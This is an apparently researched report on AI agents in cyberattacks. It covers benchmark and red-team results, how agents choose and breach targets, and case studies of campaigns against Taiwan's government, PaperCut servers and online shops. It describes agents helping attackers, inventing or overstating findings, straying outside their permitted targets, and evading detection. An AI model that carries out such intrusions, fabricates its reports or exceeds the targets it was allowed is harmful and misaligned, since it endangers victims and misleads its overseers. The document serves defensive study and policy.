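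### Whether people only notice the crude attacks

The pattern could also come from what victims notice. Agents might use subtle methods as often as simple ones, but people would mainly discover and disclose the simple attacks.

Mandiant can classify an intrusion only if it can reconstruct how it began. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that went undetected for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so the record of how the intruder entered is gone by the time anyone looks. Some intruders also erase the logs themselves. Ransomware attackers, by contrast, have to reveal themselves to get paid, and 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware victims first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. Verizon acknowledges that a "culture of secrecy" often keeps the details of incidents out of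 its data.

However, simple attacks can also go unnoticed. If someone copied the bicycle firm's open database, the firm would probably never find out, and a business of its size is unlikely to hire investigators on a suspicion. Mandiant's clients can afford a major investigation, and its records contain many zero-days. Selective reporting distorts the figures, but it could hide simple intrusions at small firms as well as subtle ones at large organisations.

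Some evidence doesn't depend on victims noticing an attack. Surveys such as Intruder's count open systems directly, although they cannot show which ones attackers used. Anthropic found its incidents in its own models' transcripts rather than through the victims, and those incidents also involved basic weaknesses. This is useful evidence against the reporting explanation, but it comes from only a few runs and covers only successful attacks.

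AI companies can also study the customers they catch misusing their models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and shared some of the results with Verizon. SOCRadar, summarising Verizon's analysis of 793 attackers, reports that phishing made up 44 per cent of the break-in techniques they sought help with, and exploitation 32 per cent. This data covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed, and it records what people asked for, whether or not it worked. A count of exposed services would miss attacks that deceive employees, which may be the easiest way into an organisation.

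Complete records of agents' attempts could help show whether agents find exposed services and weak passwords first because they are easy to check, or whether selective reporting creates that impression. If ease explains the pattern, an agent should tend to try easy checks early in a run and turn to harder ones as those fail. If selective reporting explains it, full logs should show no such tendency, and simple methods should be more common in disclosed intrusions than in undisclosed ones. Researchers would need records of every attempt, including failures, with some measure of the effort each took. They would also have to choose the runs before knowing how they ended.

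An experiment with honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract and record attackers, could test more directly whether agents find weak passwords first because these take less effort to exploit. Researchers could build many similar decoy networks with the same mixture of weaknesses, then fix the weak passwords in a randomly chosen half. If agents moved on to harder methods in the repaired networks, the result would support this explanation. The decoys would record both simple and subtle attempts, although cautious attackers might recognise and avoid them.

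Attackers' own files are another possible source, and one set is already public. The security company Dream Security recovered an archive from the attack on Taiwan. According to Tenable's account of it, the agents broke into 85 accounts by guessing passwords. They also tried the more laborious method of reviewing sample code from the government's login system, but none of the problems they found there produced a confirmed way in. The archive covers a single campaign that succeeded, and only Dream Security has published an analysis of it.

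### When harder attacks come first

The order depends on how often each check succeeds and how much effort it takes, so owners can change it. In the invented example, suppose owners fix enough passwords that the easy password check succeeds once in 1,000 tries instead of once in 100. Each success then takes 1,000 units of effort, so the harder check, which takes 500, becomes the better choice. The order switches when the password check succeeds less than once in 500 tries.

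A well-kept organisation may already have fixed most of its exposed services and weak passwords, and an attacker who wants that organisation in particular cannot move on to an easier one. Even so, checking for these weaknesses takes little effort, and one forgotten account is enough to make it worthwhile. The attackers chose the Taiwanese systems deliberately, and the agents still got in through weak passwords.

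Different rewards can also reverse the order. Weitzman's score is *R* − *c*/*p*, and so far the reward *R* has been the same for every check. Suppose the easier check leads to something worth 300 and the harder one to something worth 1,000. Their scores are then 200 and 500, so the searcher should start with the harder check. Weitzman found that a searcher should often investigate unlikely options early if the reward is large enough. A spy looking for one ministry's files might reasonably begin with an attack that would make no sense for a criminal who can use any server.

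The rule also assumes that checks are independent, which is often untrue inside one organisation. The same administrator may have set up every machine, so a failure on one makes success on the others less likely. Suppose an organisation is equally likely to be careful, with no weak passwords, or careless, with a weak password on one host in 50. The first try has a 1 in 100 chance of success, as before. Each failure makes it more likely that the organisation is careful. After 109 failures, the chance on the next host has fallen just below 1 in 500, and the check that takes more effort has the better ratio.

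Simple checks can also be worth trying early because they help with other checks. If staff reuse passwords, one correct guess may open several systems, so the guess is worth more than its success rate alone would justify. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should give priority to a box whose contents reveal something about the others, but found no simple rule for doing so. Some checks become possible only after another has succeeded. For example, an attacker can try the office login stored on the bicycle firm's camera recorder only after getting into the recorder. A target of little interest in itself can therefore be worth checking early if it gives access to others.

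An attacker can also try several approaches at once. A system running eight agents in parallel can have seven trying passwords while the eighth looks for a new flaw. Weitzman's rule doesn't cover parallel searches, and the order of attempts matters less when the attacker cares more about time than computing costs.

The largest change would come from agents that make zero-days much easier to find and use. In the example, the harder check becomes the better choice if the effort it takes falls from 100 units to below 20. In practice an attacker could save even more, because they can find a flaw once and then use it on every host that runs the program. Suppose finding the flaw takes 10,000 units, after which each attempt takes 1 unit and one in 5 succeeds. Each success then takes 5 units, plus a share of the original 10,000. With 106 or more victims, the average falls below the 100 units that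 a success takes with the easier check. If an agent reduced the effort of finding the flaw to 1,000 units, 11 victims would be enough.

This may be why zero-days in widely used business software are so prominent in Mandiant's investigations, even though they are hard to find. Kutscher reports that, on average, attackers first exploited a flaw an estimated seven days before its fix was released. Other attackers can later use the same discovery with less effort. Mandiant's researchers found that at least four groups had probably used the SAP flaw before SAP issued a fix in April 2025. Six more groups exploited it afterwards, on systems whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

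## How well do AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in controlled tests?

The strongest AI agents can exploit most of the known flaws that testers give them, and they can find zero-days in widely used software without human help. There is less evidence on how well they can pick out a weak system among thousands of secure ones, because in most tests, the testers tell the agent what to attack.

Researchers rely mainly on four kinds of test.

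| Test | What the agent receives | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | A practice system with a planted weakness | The weakness and the hidden text |
| Reproducing a known vulnerability | A program with a documented flaw, often with a description of it | A working way to use the flaw |
| Practice network | A starting point, often already inside the network | Other machines and a route between them |
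| Real network, with permission | A set of addresses, and sometimes an ordinary user's account | Which machines are weak, if any |

An authorized test on a real network best measures discovery, because nobody knows beforehand where all the weaknesses are. A practice network measures only part of it, because the agent must locate other machines but an expert has arranged a way through. Capture-the-flag exercises and tests with known vulnerabilities usually give the agent its target at the start, so they measure only whether it can break in.

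### Attacks on a single program

In 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a small set of known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions. The agent didn't have to find a vulnerable system or discover the flaw, so the test measured one step of an attack, turning a published description into a working break-in.

Tests like this have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. OpenAI has therefore stopped using its own capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, a set of known vulnerabilities, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of a model released in September. One replacement, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives the source code, the fix and a short description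 of the flaw. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program, so the score doesn't show how often a single attempt works. Some of the flaws may also have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still took control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days.

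In another test, OpenAI's experts told Astra to compromise a browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code and a working copy of each, but no flaw to start from. The experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to break a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, Astra took at most 12 hours to turn limited access into much fuller control.

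Irregular, the firm that supplied the practice networks in Anthropic's incidents, tested Astra on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the hardest, which Irregular called elite. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's advance estimates of difficulty were only roughly right.

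Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts saw Astra break the official release of a well-protected browser. The targets differed, and OpenAI let the model use up to 64 helper agents for a total of 41 hours, so extra effort may explain some of the difference in results. Anthropic's models have also improved quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench.

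The UK's AISI measures this progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models complete. Its May 2026 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the task length models could handle at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so AISI's tasks were too short to show where the model would begin to fail. Six tasks are a small sample, and experts had been timed on only some of them, but the change from 16 minutes to more than eight hours is far larger than these limitations could plausibly explain.

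### Attacks across a practice network

An agent that can break one program may still fail to carry out a whole intrusion. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular built longer scenarios to measure this. Astra's average success rate on them was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

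AISI's main practice network, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 hosts in four separate sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack on it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover finding a victim on the internet. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

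The exact counts deserve little weight, because the difference between six and three successes in ten attempts could easily be chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports an earlier GPT-5.5 result of two in ten. The evidence is firmer that some models can complete the whole sequence without human help.

The agents had to do more of the search themselves in a test on a network from a large Singapore Armed Forces defence exercise. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent systems, Cochise and OpenHands, on 46 of the exercise's hosts. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had three runs each, lasting between 2 and 5.5 hours. They found hosts, services and possible vulnerabilities in every run. OpenHands also got into a machine every time but never moved on to a second, while Cochise never got into any.

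This limit applies to two systems that used a 2025 model. Mythos Preview had to cross between parts of a network to finish AISI's exercise, so the strongest models have evidently overcome the limit in at least some networks. Incalmo found nothing on the live university network, even though it was designed for attacks across several hosts. Tung and colleagues note that it can use only actions that people have prepared in advance.

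### Agents beside human testers

On that university network, Lin and colleagues compared agents with ten security professionals. All of them received the same list of networks, an ordinary student account and a rented computer to work from. The researchers asked each professional to work for at least ten hours, and counted the first ten hours for their own system, ARTEMIS. Nobody had planted weaknesses, so the testers had to work out which machines were worth attacking.

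| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring human | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Even with models from 2025, the better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

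GPT-5 appears three times in the table with very different scores, because the software around a model affects how long it works and what it tries. On the live network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. A capture-the-flag test would not have shown this difference. On Cybench, a standard set of such exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

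The scoring also favoured difficult work, because it combined the seriousness of each weakness with the skill needed to find and exploit it, whereas professional testers usually prioritise easy openings. On seriousness alone, the better version of ARTEMIS scored 54. Only one human scored higher, with 64, and the human who won overall scored 44.

The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, but no individual found more than 13, about a quarter of the total. Most of the weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. So if one agent fails to find a way in, that is weak evidence that a network is secure, because a second agent might search elsewhere.

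AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of agents on a full copy of AISI's cloud research platform that held no real data. One agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not see. It found a misconfiguration that nobody had noticed and combined five steps to reach other users' data, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the misconfiguration. Agents can therefore find some misconfigurations that are much subtler than a database without a password.

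### How agents fail

Agents report weaknesses that do not exist. Across the two versions of ARTEMIS, 7 of 22 submissions were invalid, compared with 2 of 71 from the professionals. When AISI asked models to look for flaws by reading its source code, they produced many alarming reports that experienced engineers judged minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start, but it needed the most human time because the reports took so long to check. False reports may matter less to an attacker, who can often test a supposed weakness by trying to exploit it. Even so, the agents in the 2025 espionage campaign also invented findings, which slowed the work.

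Models also sometimes invent tools. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an old practice machine and found that they often requested attack programs that did not exist. The names looked plausible, but one wrong name could stop a whole sequence of steps.

Lost context is another common fault. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose final report contradicted its own earlier evidence and discussed files it had never opened. The early evidence had dropped out of the text available to the model, and the model could not detect the loss. In the paper's example, a model can hold 200,000 tokens, and its standing instructions take up 12,000. If each stage of the work adds 28,000 tokens, the remaining 188,000 have room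 for about 6.7 stages, so the record of the first stage starts to disappear during the seventh.

Agents can also waste effort even when they remember what they have done. Tung and colleagues found that their two systems, OpenHands and Cochise, kept track of long searches but made choices that a skilled tester would have avoided. OpenHands lost its connection to a machine eight times across its three runs. Each time, it broke in again the same way and carried on without making the connection more stable. It also searched only one part of the internal network. Cochise kept returning to minor weaknesses on one web server instead of examining other hosts, and it dismissed a possible attack without trying it because a version number didn't match. Tung and colleagues judged these choices against their own experience, not against people working on the same network, so the comparison with human testers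 is rougher than in the ARTEMIS study.

### How realistic the tests are

AISI's practice networks have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can safely try hundreds of passwords. On a defended network, doing the same might end the attack within minutes. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include defenders who respond.

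Even tests on real networks have mostly left this out. At the university, a researcher watched each agent throughout and a member of the IT department monitored the network for problems, but both knew that the attack was authorised. AISI's cloud exercise, however, used the same monitoring as AISI's live systems. A basic commercial product flagged nothing the agent did, while a more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' permissions. How likely an agent's noise is to give it away therefore depends heavily on the victim's monitoring.

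Irregular's shorter tasks offer some evidence that agents are improving more slowly at avoiding detection, known as evasion. Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored only 52 per cent in evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's set has only 22 tasks, which is too few to establish a trend.

Practice systems with planted weaknesses are also easier because a solution is certain to exist, so a good enough agent will eventually find it if it keeps trying. A real network may have no way in. Astra solved every task in ExploitBench, where a flaw was guaranteed, but failed to solve 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real systems, which had no such guarantee. The targets also differed, so the missing guarantee cannot explain the whole gap.

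Some features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. In its time measurements, AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens because the best models otherwise succeeded too often to measure. It allowed 100 million on its practice networks and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more. RAND saw one model save time and money by using what a different model had left behind after breaking into the same machine. Tests that begin with a clean system each time cannot measure that advantage.

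*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers, found that researchers often assess agents in ways that make results from different studies difficult to compare. It also warned that a success rate is little evidence of whether the agent kept to its permitted targets. This matters because some agents have entered strangers' systems during tests.

### Models that anyone can download

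Many of the highest scores come from models running without their developers' usual filters, as in AISI's tests. A criminal who uses one of these models through its developer's service has to get past those filters and may lose the account.

These controls do not work on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor its use, ban users or withdraw the model, and people can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Once open-weight models catch up with closed ones, anyone with enough computing power will have access to the strongest attacking abilities.

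Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones are fairly close. In July 2026 AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap grew between July and October. A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

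An attacker does not always need the strongest model. At the developers' listed prices, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6, which suits a search across many poorly protected systems.

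GLM-5.3 can also do more than cheap, simple checks. Its developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to an August 2026 Axios article. In late October, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so even someone who installed every update promptly would have been exposed.

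The lag gives defenders some time to use the best closed models on their own systems before attackers can run equally capable models without supervision. If the lag stays at six to seven months, a model that anyone can download will match GPT-6 Astra's abilities around March or April 2027.

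## How have criminals and states used AI agents to find victims?

In the directed attacks that investigators have described in most detail, people chose the targets, or at least the kind of target, and agents looked for ways to break in. Some operators named specific organisations. Others picked a product and attacked whoever ran it, or gave the agents long lists of businesses of one type.

### Targets chosen by name

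The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's operators entered about 30 targets into software the group had built. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The software divided the work among copies of Claude, which investigated several targets at once and kept separate records for each.

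People chose the victims, and the agents looked for their weak points. The agents catalogued hundreds of services, tested them for flaws and picked out systems that looked valuable, such as databases. In Anthropic's main example, they got in through a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. They then collected logins and tried them on other machines. Anthropic did not say whether the flaws were already public, and it confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

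People stepped in at a few important points to approve the move from investigating a target to breaking in, allow the agents to use stolen logins on other systems, and decide what data to take. In the example above, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In a second example, an agent spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

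Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Some outside experts doubted this. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in an interview with Ars Technica why the models would work so much better for these attackers than for everyone else. Outsiders also had little to check, because Anthropic's account names no victims and lists none of the traces, such as network addresses or files, that security teams usually share so that others can look for the same intruder.

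The figure of 80 or 90 per cent is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of the group's requests. At peak times the agents made several requests a second, which is good evidence that nobody was approving each one but weaker evidence for the percentage. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so it may have missed work that people did with other tools. The result also depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's two examples, the operators accounted for at most about 14 per cent of the working time, and possibly as little as 1 per cent. Their share of the important decisions would be much larger, because they chose the targets and approved the break-ins.

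According to the account, Anthropic's Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The agents that attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026 had to find more of their victims themselves. The attack came in 12 waves from 1 to 4 July, according to Tenable. The agents started at a single government website and used information it published about its login system to map 21 connected systems. They later reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, several of the government's technology suppliers and a government email system. They took more than 2,564 personnel records.

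Accounts differ on how much of this the agents decided. Amir Becker of Dream Security, the company that recovered the attackers' files, called the agents' autonomy unprecedented for an attack on a government. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called the operation "near-autonomous" because people chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software. Tenable uses Surace's term but reports that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors. Both descriptions could be accurate if a person named the government as the target and the agents then followed connections from one system to the next.

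The difference affects the question of who was responsible. The attack moved from the government to nuclear safety and then to energy, an order that matches China's known intelligence interests and so suggests a Chinese operator. If the agents chose that order, it is weaker evidence of what the operator wanted. The language of the files is separate evidence, because the operator's internal messages were in the simplified Chinese script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional script used in Taiwan. Tenable thinks the operator was most likely a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, but it could not rule out direct state sponsorship or someone posing as Chinese.

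Besides the guessed passwords, Tenable mentions misconfigurations, exposed administration pages and flaws in how the servers checked logins, all of which ordinary security testing could have found. No single known vulnerability explains the campaign. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that the attack took place but did not name a state. The details still depend on Dream Security's analysis.

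### Targets chosen by their software

At the end of August 2026, an attacker started with a product rather than an organisation. The product was PaperCut, a program for tracking and charging for printing that many customers run on their own servers. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes how the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to develop and test a way of exploiting two flaws in PaperCut. GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract attackers, had been tracking one of the attacker's internet addresses since early July, when someone was using it to attack several other companies' products.

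The attacker practised on a private copy of PaperCut while compiling lists of targets from a commercial service that scans the internet and sells the results. Finding victims took little effort because the service had already recorded them. Hundreds of agents then attacked real servers.

According to GreyNoise figures reported in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026), the agents compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in under four hours. Once the automated campaign was running, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, too fast for anyone to review each break-in as the operators in Anthropic's case did.

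Education accounted for 204 of the victims, which GreyNoise attributes to the many schools and universities that use PaperCut. The attacker probably didn't single them out. A small firm such as the bicycle shop would have been just as exposed if it had run PaperCut on a server open to the internet.

The total of 395 covers intrusions of very different depth. The agents collected login details from 280 victims but gained administrator control over the whole network at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent. Gaining that control took between five and 144 minutes, and seven minutes at one US high school. The attacker may have been collecting ways in for other criminals to use, but neither GreyNoise nor Blackpoint Cyber, a security company that investigated the campaign separately, could establish the final purpose. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise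 440+ Instances* (2026) reports that both companies traced the activity to the same internet address, which a third company, Arctic Wolf, had already flagged. That makes the campaign one of the better-supported cases, although the victim count comes from GreyNoise alone.

*Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (Ahmed, 2026) calls the two flaws zero-days, while The Hacker News calls them recently disclosed. Both terms were accurate at different times. In late August, PaperCut confirmed that attackers were using the flaws and released emergency fixes. GreyNoise dates this attacker's work on them to 31 August, so most of the 395 organisations were probably open to a known vulnerability whose fix was only days old. PaperCut also urged customers to restrict access to the server from the public internet. Organisations that had already done so would have been much harder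 to find through a scanning service.

Attackers have also used agents against other products, with less dramatic results. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a lone Chinese-speaking operator known as knaithe. The operator's misconfigured agent exposed the whole workspace, including target lists and records of attacks. According to Tenable's summary of the findings, the agent searched for weaknesses in installations of Langflow and n8n, two programs for building automated workflows. The agent was useful mainly for this searching, and the operator carried out the confirmed intrusions by hand. The operator stole data from three Citrix network devices and took control of 11 servers running a programming tool called Marimo.

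In JADEPUFFER, the extortion attack that began with a known vulnerability in Langflow, the agent did more of the work after getting in. When one step failed, the security company Sysdig recorded the agent working out the cause and issuing a corrected version within 31 seconds.

### Targets chosen by type of business

Another group chose its victims by what they sold and how many visitors they had. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes how the security company NorForge discovered the campaign through an exposed service. Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates AI agents working towards a goal. NorForge found more than 20 Cairn control panels that were probably in malicious use and that their owners had mistakenly left open to anyone on the internet. The owners' agents were looking for the same kind of mistake in other systems.

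Fourteen of the panels seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. Each project had a starting point and a goal. The agents posted their findings to a shared board for other agents to use, and a person could add hints. The group appeared to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems so it could make money from that access later.

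A typical task covered shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia with traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million. An automated browser had already checked that each site would accept an order. A model therefore began the expensive work of studying a site for hours only after cheaper software had removed dead sites and shops too small to be worth attacking. The bicycle firm might have fallen below the lower traffic limit. The upper limit may have been meant to exclude the best-defended shops. Snorre concluded that the group had automated much of the work of giving tasks to the agents.

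Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) summarises a NorForge investigation that the news agency Reuters reviewed. The agents attacked more than 1,200 websites and compromised sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the machinery maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. They spent hours on each attempt with little supervision. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that the campaign began on 25 September and that Reuters could not determine whether the attackers stole any data.

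In one project that NorForge examined, the agents reached their goal by planting a program on a large US retailer's website that would let the attackers keep controlling the site. *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also describes lasting access as the apparent aim. Such control could be enough to steal from customers who enter their card details on a retailer's site, but control of a manufacturer's website would not by itself give access to its factories or internal files.

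Each successful intrusion cost about $50. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a cost of about $5 for each project, whether or not it succeeded. The two figures are roughly consistent, since $5 attempts cost $50 per success if one in ten succeeds. The same calculation, effort divided by probability of success, determines the best order of search. The published totals suggest about one success in 12, or $60 each, but they are rounded, and one counts companies while the other counts websites. The estimates probably leave out the operator's time and the cost of compiling the target list. Even so, they imply that an attacker can afford many failures, which affects who is worth attacking.

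In September 2026, Google described a faster campaign in which a criminal group used a system of several agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called it a mass exploitation campaign and expected criminals to prefer attacks that move faster than defenders can respond. The total is hard to compare with the others because it counts credentials instead of organisations, and one company could hold hundreds of credentials.

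### How the agents got in

The table compares the five campaigns for which the most detail is public.

| Campaign | Who chose the targets | Way in | What people still did | Known victims | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, September 2025 | People named about 30 organisations | Flaws in code, then stolen credentials | Approved break-ins, use of logins and data theft | A handful | Anthropic |
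| Taiwan, July 2026 | People chose the government; agents found connected systems | Weak passwords, misconfigurations and login flaws | Set objectives and built the system | 85 accounts, plus organisations beyond the first site | Dream Security, through Tenable; the ministry confirmed the attack |
| knaithe, July 2026 | One person compiled target lists | Mainly known vulnerabilities | Carried out the confirmed break-ins | 3 network devices and 11 servers | Unit 42, through Tenable |
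| PaperCut, August–September 2026 | One attacker chose a product and looked up who exposed it | Two newly disclosed vulnerabilities | Prepared the attack, compiled the lists and excluded some countries | 395 organisations | GreyNoise |
| Online shops, from September 2026 | People set the criteria; software filtered the list | Vulnerabilities that agents found on each site | Set goals and could add hints | Sites of over 100 companies | Snorre and Reuters |

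Only the Taiwanese campaign clearly relied on weak passwords and misconfigurations to get in. The PaperCut attacker and knaithe mostly used known vulnerabilities. The espionage group got in through flaws in code, then used credentials to move around. The online shop cases are harder to classify because "vulnerabilities" could include old flaws, new flaws and misconfigurations.

This looks more like the breach statistics from Verizon and Mandiant, in which exploits outnumber stolen passwords, than Anthropic's test incidents, in which basic weaknesses were most common. One likely reason is that an attacker who wants many victims can reuse a working exploit, as the PaperCut attacker did, but has to start guessing passwords again for each organisation. Guessing makes more sense for an attacker who wants to break into a particular government and will keep trying until something works.

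Most of the cases involved systems that accepted connections from the internet: the print servers, the shops, the Citrix devices and the first Taiwanese website. The shops and the government website had to accept them to serve the public, but a print server usually does not need to.

Five cases are too few to show how often agents use each method, and they are not a random sample. Investigators learned of the Taiwanese, knaithe and online shop campaigns from files or control panels that the attackers had left unprotected. Anthropic learned of the espionage campaign because the group used a model that Anthropic could monitor. A careful attacker running an open-weight model on private computers might not appear in any of these records. Snorre found no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn panels but suspected that state groups know how to secure theirs.

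Most of the investigators also sell security products, and a striking account of autonomous attackers is good publicity for them, so their figures are most useful when someone else can check them. Reuters reviewed NorForge's findings, and three companies independently saw the PaperCut attacker's address. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to do a similar check on its estimate of how much work the AI did.

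### When agents ignored the operator's choice

Even when a person chose the targets, the agents did not always keep to them. The PaperCut attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, mostly former Soviet ones, but Markovic reports that they broke into organisations in several of those countries, including Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. GreyNoise concluded that such operations can depart from the attacker's intentions once they run on their own.

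Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes the opposite error, in which agents skipped targets that their operator would probably have wanted. The operator, working alone from Taiwan, built a group of 12 agents with different roles and used it against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, emergency services and gambling sites. The operator told the agents to work independently and not to ask questions. The agents skipped some targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged them to be outside the task.

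The campaign's list of targets also differed greatly from its list of victims. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and providers of emergency services, where the attacker took medical and personal data, but found no clear goal beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible. Many of the agents ran on less capable models on the operator's own computers, made frequent mistakes and produced more material than one person could easily read. Acronis considers such failures severely underreported, which is plausible because organisations seldom have a reason to publish anything about a failed attack.

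### Official warnings in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with inexpensive open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

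Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is about 52 a day, up from at most about seven. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't show how many. Reports may arrive weeks after the attack, and a single intrusion at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file separately. A newly disclosed flaw in a popular product could also cause a sudden increase without any AI.

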